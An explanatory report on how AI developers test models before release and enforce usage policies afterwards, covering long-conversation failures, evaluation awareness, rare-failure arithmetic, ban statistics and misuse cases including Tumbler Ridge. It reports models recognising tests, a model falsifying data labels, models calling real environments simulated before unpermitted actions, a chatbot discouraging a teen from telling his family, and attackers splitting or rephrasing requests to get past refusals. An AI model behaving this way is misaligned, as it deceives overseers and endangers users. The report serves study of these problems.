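Many safety tests consist of a single request or a short exchange, and only the final answer is graded. A chatbot can pass them and still give unsafe answers to someone who talks to it for hours. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

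In the same month as the statement, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide in April, filed a lawsuit. He had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot periodically suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended. The chatbot could have passed a test that checked only whether it suggested a hotline.

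Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. That month, OpenAI built a set of difficult long conversations and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in them.

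Longer conversations are riskier even if the safeguards don't weaken. Suppose each answer in a difficult conversation has a 1% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others. After 100 answers, the chance of at least one unsafe answer is 63%. The true figure is probably lower, because a conversation that has gone wrong once is likely to go wrong again, so failures would be concentrated in fewer conversations. Still, a model that gives safe answers 99% of the time may give at least one unsafe answer in much more than 1% of long conversations.

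A warning sign can also be spread over several conversations. A user might hint at a plan to hurt someone on Monday, then ask a seemingly innocent practical question in a new chat on Thursday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described "safety summaries", short notes about serious warning signs in earlier chats that are kept for a limited time. On deliberately hard tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Gains of this size suggest that the model had often missed the connection between chats.

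Testers who start every conversation with a blank history also can't observe the effects of memory. OpenAI saw some cases in which a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. The company also tests many small training changes separately before combining them, and those tests can miss problems that the combination causes. OpenAI does evaluate the combined model, but that helps only if the evaluation covers whatever got worse.

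Developers have begun to test for these problems directly. OpenAI tested Astra with simulated users whose messages changed in response to the model's answers, and graded every answer in the conversation rather than only the last, as its standard tests do. This method is closer to real use, although the simulated user is a program and may not behave like a person in distress.

Replaying real conversations is less helpful for finding problems that develop over many messages. If a new model would gradually lead a user astray over 50 messages, a replay won't show it, because the old model wrote every answer but the last. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, but they call those experiments preliminary.

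### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Models seem to have the information to do this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes training a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models as they read test prompts and prompts from real use. For every model, the classifier could tell the two apart with an AUROC above 0.7, meaning that, given one prompt of each kind, it would pick out the test more than 70% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The result does not prove that the models act on the difference.

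Developers often look for test awareness in a model's chain of thought, where it might write that a scenario seems artificial. But a model can recognise a test without writing this down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a comparison of two Claude models by the UK's AI Security Institute:

| Model | Identified a test when asked afterwards | Mentioned a test unprompted |
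|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.5% | 2.3% |

The newer model was much better at identifying tests, but anyone who read only its unprompted remarks would have concluded that it was less aware of being tested.

Awareness of being tested can also change a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites an experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model took covert actions. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers altered the thoughts directly.

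The problem affected the review of Astra. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

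OpenAI replayed about 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff with both models, and Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than the other model. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had said it suspected a test, the reduction was about 57%. So Astra's advantage doesn't seem to come from tasks where it said it suspected a test. But Astra may have recognised tests without saying so, and the figures for the two Claude models suggest that this can be common.

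Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Astra often considered whether the UK institute's hacking scenarios were simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this influenced its attacks. If Astra attacked only when it correctly believed that nobody could get hurt, the test overstates the danger. But other developers' models have wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated before taking actions they were not permitted to take, so a model's belief that its targets are fake is not very reassuring.

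### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even if a developer has written the right test and the model doesn't recognise it as a test, the developer can miss a failure because it is rare. If the model fails on a proportion *p* of requests, the chance that *n* independent requests all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the failure rate is 1 in 100,000, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

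| True failure rate | Chance of seeing a failure in 10,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance | Failures in a billion messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 3,000,000 | 1,000 |

The same formula shows that a perfect score can't rule out a large number of failures after release. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate compatible with no failures in *n* tests, at 95% confidence. For large *n*, this is about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean tests, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures in a billion messages.

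Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while models in public use handle billions a day. How much this gap matters depends on the harm. A developer can tolerate a few thousand rude answers, but a single set of working instructions for a nerve agent could be catastrophic.

Jones and colleagues propose a way to use a small test set to estimate the risk across a larger set of requests. A model's answers vary, so a request it refuses once might succeed on the five-hundredth attempt. They therefore estimate each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that any one answer to it shows the bad behaviour. If request *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the chance of at least one failure across *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). Most of the risk usually comes from a few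 requests with unusually high probabilities, and a larger set will tend to include requests with even higher ones.

They found that this worsening follows a pattern in which each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the negative logarithm of the worst probability by roughly the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 requests works once in 10,000 attempts and the worst of 1,000 works once in 1,000. The negative logarithm has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter, the worst of 10,000 requests should work about once in 180 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 50. The developer can therefore predict failures without having observed any in ordinary testing.

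The researchers tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. They extrapolated from at most 1,000 requests to as many as 90,000. Their forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. This is useful as an early warning but rather imprecise for a launch decision. The method also assumes that the test requests come from the same population as the real ones, which is seldom true.

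### Why tests are not random samples of use

Developers could test on a random sample of real messages, but this would be very inefficient for rare harms. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.05% show signs of suicidal thinking. A random sample of 10,000 messages would therefore contain about one message showing possible signs of psychosis or mania and five showing signs of suicidal thinking. Finding these messages is also difficult, because a classifier that wrongly flagged just 1% of ordinary messages would produce about 100 false alarms in that sample.

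Suppose the model mishandles one in ten of the messages that show psychosis or mania. Its failure rate across all messages is then 1 in 100,000, and a developer would need to test about 300,000 random messages for a 95% chance of seeing it fail. If the developer instead tests only messages that show psychosis or mania, about 30 are enough, because this failure can't occur on the other messages.

Developers also choose test cases that earlier models got wrong. In OpenAI's set of more than 1,000 challenging mental health conversations, for example, an updated GPT-5 met the company's standard 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI had picked these conversations for their difficulty, so the older version was certainly failing fewer than 73% of distressed users overall. Such a test is good for comparing two models on a known weakness, but its score is a poor measure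 of how often the weakness will affect real people.

Williams and colleagues looked at types of bad behaviour that had become at least 1.5 times more or less common after a new GPT-5-series model came out. OpenAI's tests on challenging prompts had predicted the direction of the change in 7 of 13 cases, about what chance would give. Replaying a random sample of real conversations predicted it in 12 of 13.

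For GPT-5.4, replay predicted no better overall than assuming that every type of misbehaviour would stay as common as before, mainly because many of the rates hardly changed. Its worst error was predicting 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies when the true rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of this 21-fold error to differences between the replay environment and the real one, which better engineering might fix.

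Replay can also miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a million replays have only about a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI therefore still relies on red teaming and targeted tests for the rarest and most severe harms, but these methods require someone to think of the harm first.

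## What does enforcement after release catch?

Enforcement works from what users do with a model, so it can catch misuse that nobody thought to test for, if the developer notices it. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish accounts of misuse they have stopped.

### From a flag to a ban

Many cases begin with an automated flag from a classifier or from *hash matching*, which computes a short code from each upload and compares it with the codes of known child abuse images. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) lists user reports as the other main route. Some cases also come from outsiders. For example, the research project All Eyes on Wagner, which tracks a Russian mercenary organisation, alerted Anthropic to a Russian speaker who was using Claude to produce propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

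People can closely review only a small share of what these systems flag. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day, so software must have made most of the decisions. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes the work of a dedicated team that handles sophisticated cases.

The investigators start from a suspicious account and look for others that belong to the same operation, because banning one account does little to stop someone who has spares. One man in Bangladesh who was mass-producing fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts.

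Investigators also try to work out who is behind the activity, which is called *attribution*. They compare account records, the content of conversations and public sources. Anthropic linked three accounts to Iranian state propaganda institutions although their users had hidden their location. The users had repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were, some of their documents had official footers, and public sources confirmed several of the roles. Attribution is often less certain than this. Anthropic rates its confidence in many of its conclusions as low, medium or high, and sometimes it can't name anyone.

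The company then warns the user, suspends the account or bans it. In serious cases it may also pass information to governments, victims and other companies. Anthropic banned suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, after they used Claude in their attacks. It also contacted the authorities, industry partners and victims.

Sharing information between AI companies is useful because offenders use more than one product, and a ban by one company doesn't affect their accounts at another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of operations that appeared to use several companies' models. In one case, OpenAI noticed that someone it had dealt with before was active again on its platform, and told Anthropic. Anthropic investigated and found an account using Claude to write political tweets for Kenya in batches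 of 50, with instructions to make them look like spontaneous public opinion.

### What the ban figures measure

Anthropic publishes enforcement figures every six months. The table uses figures from the February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of its Transparency Hub. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
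|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and Anthropic's page does not explain why. Claude may have gained many users, or a larger share of them may have misused it. Anthropic may have improved its detection, enforced its rules more strictly, or faced a wave of automated sign-ups. These explanations have very different implications for safety.

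The total also mixes different offences. The two editions from 2025 mention only violations of the usage policy, while the two from 2026 add breaches of the consumer and commercial terms and of the policy on supported regions. Anthropic may have widened the count or just described it more fully. Either way, a student who gets help with algebra in a country where Claude isn't available can count the same as someone who uses Claude to write malware. And since one person can hold dozens of accounts, the 11.4 million bans could cover far fewer people.

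Appeals rose roughly in line with bans, but successful appeals rose about 25-fold. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more people, though it may also have become more lenient when reviewing appeals.

The 42,000 overturned bans equal about 0.4% of all bans in the period. The true error rate is probably higher, because some people who lose an account unfairly never appeal. If everyone had appealed and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, Anthropic would have reversed about 1.2 million bans. That estimate is almost certainly too high, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal and someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to. The published figures can't narrow the large gap between 42,000 and 1.2 million.

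A change in detection can affect how much child abuse material a company reports. Anthropic reported 421 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such material, in late 2024, 613 in early 2025 and 5,005 in late 2025. In early 2026 it submitted 15,079 reports. Over this time it added classifiers that can recognise abusive images nobody has catalogued yet. These accounted for 2,018 of the 2026 reports, while hash matching, the older method, accounted for 12,614. The new classifiers caught material that hash matching would have missed, but they explain only a small part of the rise.

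Ban totals are therefore a better measure of how much enforcement a company does than of how much misuse there is. To estimate misuse, Anthropic would need to separate bans by reason, report the number of active accounts, and have people review a random sample of unflagged accounts. This review would be expensive and raise privacy concerns, but it is the only direct way to find out what the detectors miss.

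### The 832 accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a smaller set of bans in much more detail. It studies 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and human investigators found them. The researchers selected banned accounts whose activity they knew well enough to match against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods, so the sample isn't random.

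They summarized each account's activity and extracted the methods from the summaries, which gave 13,873 observations. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) had used Claude to develop malware. Many had also asked for help hiding malicious code from security software. Far fewer used Claude once they were inside a victim's network. 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for *lateral movement*, getting from one compromised computer to others.

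Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points were for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could help, and up to 30 for actual or potential harm. They added the components instead of multiplying them so that an account with working malware but no known victim would still score well above zero. The scores measure how worrying a case is, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

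The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are moving towards more dangerous activities, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

Better detection could account for the whole rise. Suppose there were 1,000 lower-risk and 500 higher-risk attackers in each half of the year, and Anthropic at first caught a fifth of each group, then improved its detection enough to catch half of the higher-risk group.

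| | Lower-risk | Higher-risk | Higher-risk share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attackers, in each half | 1,000 | 500 | 33% |
| Caught in the first half | 200 | 100 | 33% |
| Caught in the second half | 200 | 250 | 56% |

These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the reported change exactly, even though no attacker behaves differently. The sample could also be biased in the other direction. If the most capable attackers became better at hiding, it would understate the danger.

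Two features of the study make the problem worse. Attackers who do more with Claude leave longer records, so they are more likely to have met the study's requirement for enough detail. The study's measurements also overlap with the detection system, because Anthropic's classifiers supply part of the harm score and Claude grades the user's technical skill. A change to the classifiers could alter both which accounts Anthropic catches and how it scores them.

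Some evidence suggests a real shift. In the second half of the year, accounts used Claude less to build tools and more for steps that usually follow a break-in, such as listing the accounts on a network. This fits the authors' interpretation, but this evidence comes from the same sample. The overall mix of methods changed little, and the median account used 16 methods in both halves. A more convincing test would apply one fixed set of detectors to random samples of accounts from both periods.

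The study is more useful as a description of the attackers whom Anthropic caught. Users' technical skill and the number of methods they used only weakly predicted the rest of their risk score. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 scored the maximum of 100 but used 30 methods, fewer than several low-risk accounts. The group stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human direction. Nobody could have discovered this by grading Claude's answers to single requests.

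### Who was asking, and why

The right response to many requests depends on who is asking and what they will do with the answer. A pre-release tester has to invent these details, but during enforcement the developer can learn some of them by looking at everything an account has asked for and comparing it with events elsewhere.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an account that asked Claude to write and rewrite news articles. Publishers do this every day, so a model that refused would be of little use to them. Anthropic found that the articles were going to about 70 websites posing as independent local newsrooms, with invented journalists. The operator sometimes had the same story rewritten with opposite political slants for different audiences. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda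 within three minutes of one another.

Anthropic traced the network to a French advertising agency that seemed to change its politics according to who was paying, though Anthropic couldn't confirm who the customers were. It banned the account and published a sample of the sites so that others could act against them.

By then the network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but few real people seem to have read them. Anthropic placed the operation in the second of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which researchers use to measure how far an influence campaign spreads. The company says it acted before the network could build an audience. But it also says that influence operations often fail to find one, so the ban may not be the only reason this network didn't.

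Another user, who worked in Chinese, asked for translations to and from Syrian Arabic and for advice on making messages sound natural, as an aid worker or a journalist might. This user was offering people in Syria money to inform on Uyghur armed units. The user also gave Claude material from monitored group chats and had it pick out people who might be vulnerable because of money troubles or separation from their families. Anthropic concluded, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security.

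A request to profile people by their weaknesses is suspicious by itself, and better training before release might have led Claude to refuse it. Claude did refuse several of the worst requests, including one for help with covert interrogation. But no amount of training could have enabled Claude to recognize a single message in Syrian Arabic as part of a recruitment attempt.

Software can be even harder to judge in pieces. A single subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude to program a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. Much of the work would have resembled ordinary engineering for a telephone company. The user also had Claude remove the warrant requirement from the part of the system that writes a dossier on any phone number. This is a small change in the code,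 but it matters because an intelligence agency uses the system. Anthropic banned the user, which stopped further development with Claude, but the agency was already running the system on its own computers.

Some users deliberately break up their projects. Claude refused nine out of ten of one Iranian actor's direct requests for plainly malicious software. The safeguards were less consistent when the actor divided the work into what looked like separate web-development tasks. The model had therefore learned to refuse the kind of request found in a standard misuse test, but the actor got further with requests that would count as harmless in such a test.

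OpenAI's recent cases include even more innocent requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian influence campaign. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them use it to create campaign material.

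The reports described the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that Russian operatives appeared to control it through an invented person, and that its local researchers apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Much of what it published was their own genuine research. The campaign mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, and some of its false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. The operators used ChatGPT for some fakes, including supposedly leaked documents.

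A test before release could hardly have counted requests to tidy up a manager's weekly reports as failures, because it would be absurd for a model to refuse them. But once OpenAI could read the reports, it learned about parts of the campaign that didn't involve ChatGPT. Huo (2026) notes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that nobody had previously attributed some of these activities to Russia.

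OpenAI has learned about other operations in the same way. In February 2026, the company disclosed that ChatGPT had refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the same user had also asked for edits to status reports, from which OpenAI inferred a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent that went beyond the refused plan. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that revealed details of another operation by asking ChatGPT to polish their work reports.

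The Iranian campaign pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran under the names of seven fake journalists. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished under these names in about a dozen outlets, one with almost two million Facebook followers. The operators asked ChatGPT to improve long articles and draft pitches to editors, as any freelance writer might, so the deception becomes visible only when the same group pitches under seven names.

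OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level. Although the campaign had an unusually wide reach, its operators used ChatGPT mostly for paperwork. OpenAI observed that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Banning the accounts probably did little more than inconvenience the Russian operators. Exposing the front organisation may well have done them more damage, since its usefulness depended on people believing it was independent.

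The two companies' findings also support each other. OpenAI saw signs of a connection between the Latin American campaign and Politology, an organisation that reportedly continues the influence work of Russia's Wagner Group. A month earlier, Anthropic had linked its user in the Central African Republic to Politology. That user had asked Claude for propaganda, job descriptions, staff contracts and a scoring system for employees' articles. Neither company could have seen both operations in its own logs. The agreement is encouraging, but OpenAI made no formal attribution and may have read Anthropic's report before finishing its own.

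### How findings return to classifiers and tests

A ban affects only the people investigators have identified. To stop others from doing the same thing, the developer has to change its safeguards, and Anthropic's reports usually say how it did this. In the summer of 2025, the company found that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and extort money from them. After banning the accounts, Anthropic began building a classifier for this kind of activity, added another detection method to its standard enforcement system, and shared technical details with partners.

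Guru and colleagues report that the study of 832 accounts led to broader changes. Anthropic updated its classifiers to look for the behaviour most common among high-risk attackers, and is developing ways to detect attacks that a model runs over many steps. On its most capable models, it now blocks clearly prohibited requests, such as those for ransomware, as they arrive. Security professionals often need help with work that an attacker might also want done, so the company sends some requests for such work through a programme that verifies the user.

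Enforcement findings can also lead to changes in the model. In a group of cases involving Chinese police and state security, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest, but the user rephrased the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets. In a related case, Claude helped across many sessions and no safeguard stopped it. Anthropic says it is using these failures in training and in new safeguards.

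Conventional weapons are the clearest example of enforcement informing pre-release review. Since November 2025, Anthropic's investigators have found users developing software for rockets, drones and other arms, a kind of misuse that its earlier threat reports had not covered. The September report describes six cases, from China, Russia and Yemen. The Yemeni group was writing missile guidance software and divided the work so that no single session revealed its purpose. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

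Anthropic banned the accounts and introduced classifiers for weapons development and powerful explosives. Alongside the report, its researchers built new evaluations of how well a model can locate people from fragments of information and engineer weapons such as a drone that hits a moving target. They found that models were steadily improving at these tasks. Testers can now run these evaluations on a model before its release, much as OpenAI turned the Hugging Face break-in into a test for Astra.

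A new test or classifier is evidence that a company has responded to an incident, but not that the response works. For example, Anthropic expects the operator in Bangladesh to come back with new accounts and has built detection around his habits, which he can change. The company could check its fixes by replaying the requests from a past operation, in their original order, against each new model and its safeguards. It could then publish the share of requests that still got through without revealing their contents.

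## What does enforcement after release miss?

When a developer bans an account, the person who used it can open another one, switch to a different company's product or carry on without AI. In the gravest known example, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

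### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but didn't report it because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's threshold for a referral.

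OpenAI confirmed that staff had considered going to the police, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. The husband of the murdered educational assistant, who is suing the company, alleges that its investigators recommended a referral and that it twice rejected the recommendation, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province, relying on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team. OpenAI says that Altman was not involved and that its valuation and public image played no part in the decision, and no court has ruled on the dispute.

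The letter suggests that the old criteria were narrow. OpenAI has since made them more flexible, because someone planning violence may not mention the target, means and timing to a chatbot. If half of attackers mentioned each of these, independently of the others, only one in eight would mention all three, and a rule that required all three would miss the rest. OpenAI's rule may have been looser, but any rule that requires a complete plan will miss people who keep part of it to themselves.

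A federal judge unsealed most of the shooter's chat logs in December 2026. *‘Barbie with a body count’* (Johnson, 2026) reports on the complaints that quote them. The complaints say that in spring 2025 she told ChatGPT she enjoyed thinking about carrying out a mass-casualty attack. In other conversations, she allegedly said that she had access to firearms, discussed particular places as targets and wrote that she was going to attack one of them.

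If she wrote those other messages before the ban, OpenAI had evidence of a target and of means, and its decision is hard to defend even under the old threshold. If she wrote them after it, the reviewers in June could not have seen them, and OpenAI's mistake was failing to notice her second account.

OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who came back, but it missed her second account. The company found the account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police. The widower says in his complaint that ChatGPT's last message to her arrived on the day of the attack.

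OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. By its count, ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). These figures are a reasonable defence of the model's training, but they raise doubts about OpenAI's enforcement. Each refusal was a small sign that the user wanted something ChatGPT shouldn't provide. If even a few hundred of them came from the second account, software that counted refusals might have alerted a reviewer to it.

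### What OpenAI changed

In the February letter, OpenAI promised to keep improving its referral criteria with the Canadian government and outside experts, and to set up direct contacts with Canadian police. It also promised to direct distressed users to local services, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence. O'Leary added that under the newer criteria OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June.

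OpenAI had begun working on those criteria with mental health and policing experts several months before the letter, so it may have adopted some of them before the attack. If so, it could have applied them to accounts it had already banned. When a company lowers its threshold only for new cases, it doesn't correct old decisions that it would now consider wrong.

Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). By September, Eby was accusing OpenAI of walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*), and 30 new plaintiffs had brought the number of claims to 37 (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*).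 The province filed its own suit on 21 September, seeking damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police. The court will hear that motion on 11 February 2027, a year and a day after the shooting.

OpenAI has added measures short of closing an account. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) describes a feature that lets ChatGPT end a chat in which someone seems to be fixating on violence. After several such chats, OpenAI may pause the account. A user who expects to get a paused account back has less reason than a banned user to open a new one under another name.

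### Would a referral have prevented the attack?

Nobody can know whether another report to the police would have made a difference. Canadian police had dealt with the shooter several times before the attack, and she had been apprehended under the province's Mental Health Act more than once. Officers who already knew her might have learned little from another report, or they might have gained a record they lacked of what she said when she thought nobody was listening, and checked whether she could get a gun.

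The contents of the report would have mattered too. OpenAI says more than 10,000 of the messages did not mention the school or any of the plaintiffs. If so, a referral in June 2025 could have warned the police about a person but probably not about a place. The police would have had to keep that warning in mind for almost eight months.

The uncertainty about the outcome doesn't settle whether OpenAI made the right decision, because a referral can be justified even if it would have failed. The reviewers should have weighed the chances that she was dangerous and that the police could do something about it against the harm of sending officers to someone who was only fantasising. OpenAI says its current criteria would favour a referral. Its reviewers would presumably reach that answer on the information they had in June, although it's easier to be confident about a rule after learning how the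 case ended.

### The flags in the Raine case

In the Tumbler Ridge case, a person at least reviewed the flagged account. The parents of Adam Raine, the California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that hundreds of flags on his messages led to no action.

In their complaint against OpenAI, the parents allege that the company's moderation software flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with a confidence score above 50% and 23 with a score above 90%. They say OpenAI still did not cut off the conversations or alert anyone who could have helped.

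In its reply of November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use, including by bypassing its safeguards. The parents' figures and OpenAI's could both be accurate, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a crisis line while a separate classifier logs warnings that nobody reads.

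Messages that show signs of suicidal thinking might go unread simply because there are too many for any team to read. At the rate OpenAI has estimated, they make up about 500,000 of every billion ChatGPT messages.

But a reviewer doesn't need to read them all, because flags are stronger evidence when many come from one account. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000. Someone who sends 5,000 harmless messages will get about five false flags, and chance alone will practically never produce 377. A novelist writing about suicide could still trigger that many, since the errors would all have the same cause, but a reviewer could usually recognize such a case after a few minutes' reading. If the complaint's numbers are right, OpenAI's software had gathered strong evidence about this user, but OpenAI had no process that acted on the total number of flags.

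It is less obvious what OpenAI should have done next. A ban protects other people from a user, but it does little for someone who is a danger to himself, and it ends the chatbot's suggestions to call a crisis line. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. The next month it began offering parents of teenage users alerts about signs of acute distress, which is closer to what the Raines say was missing. Other families have since sued, including the mother in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*.

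### How much happens before a ban

Even a successful ban may come too late to protect the first victims. Anthropic's September 2026 report gives the length of several hacking operations or stages within them.

| Time taken | What the attackers did |
|---|---|
| About 3 hours | Went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems |
| About 34 hours | Copied over 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations |
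| About 4 days | Attacked roughly 30 AI companies with similar techniques |
| About 3 weeks | Used one victim's stolen key to attack other organisations |
| A month | Ran a campaign against European political groups entirely on stolen keys |

The stolen keys are *API keys*, the codes a business's software uses to access a model. Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters group took one from a victim and used it to run Claude for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and continued their attack on a non-profit organisation. In the month-long campaign, a single French-speaking attacker took about 140,000 records, including information on people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns.

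A stolen key makes an attacker harder to spot because the activity appears in the developer's records under the key's owner, who may be a long-standing customer with a lot of ordinary traffic. The French-speaking attacker rotated between several stolen keys so that the requests would blend in with the owners' own. Closing an owner's account would also cut off an innocent business, so an investigator has reason to be sure before closing it.

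ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. A Russian espionage group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. These totals cover whole operations, so we can't tell from them how much data a faster ban would have kept safe.

Enforcement after release can come too late when thefts happen quickly. If an attacker starts on a new victim every two days and needs only a few hours to complete each theft, a ban after three weeks comes after about ten victims, and a ban after one week comes after about four. Even a ban on the second day is too late for the first victim. Faster enforcement therefore mostly protects later victims, while protecting the first depends on the model refusing or on a filter that blocks the answer as the model writes it.

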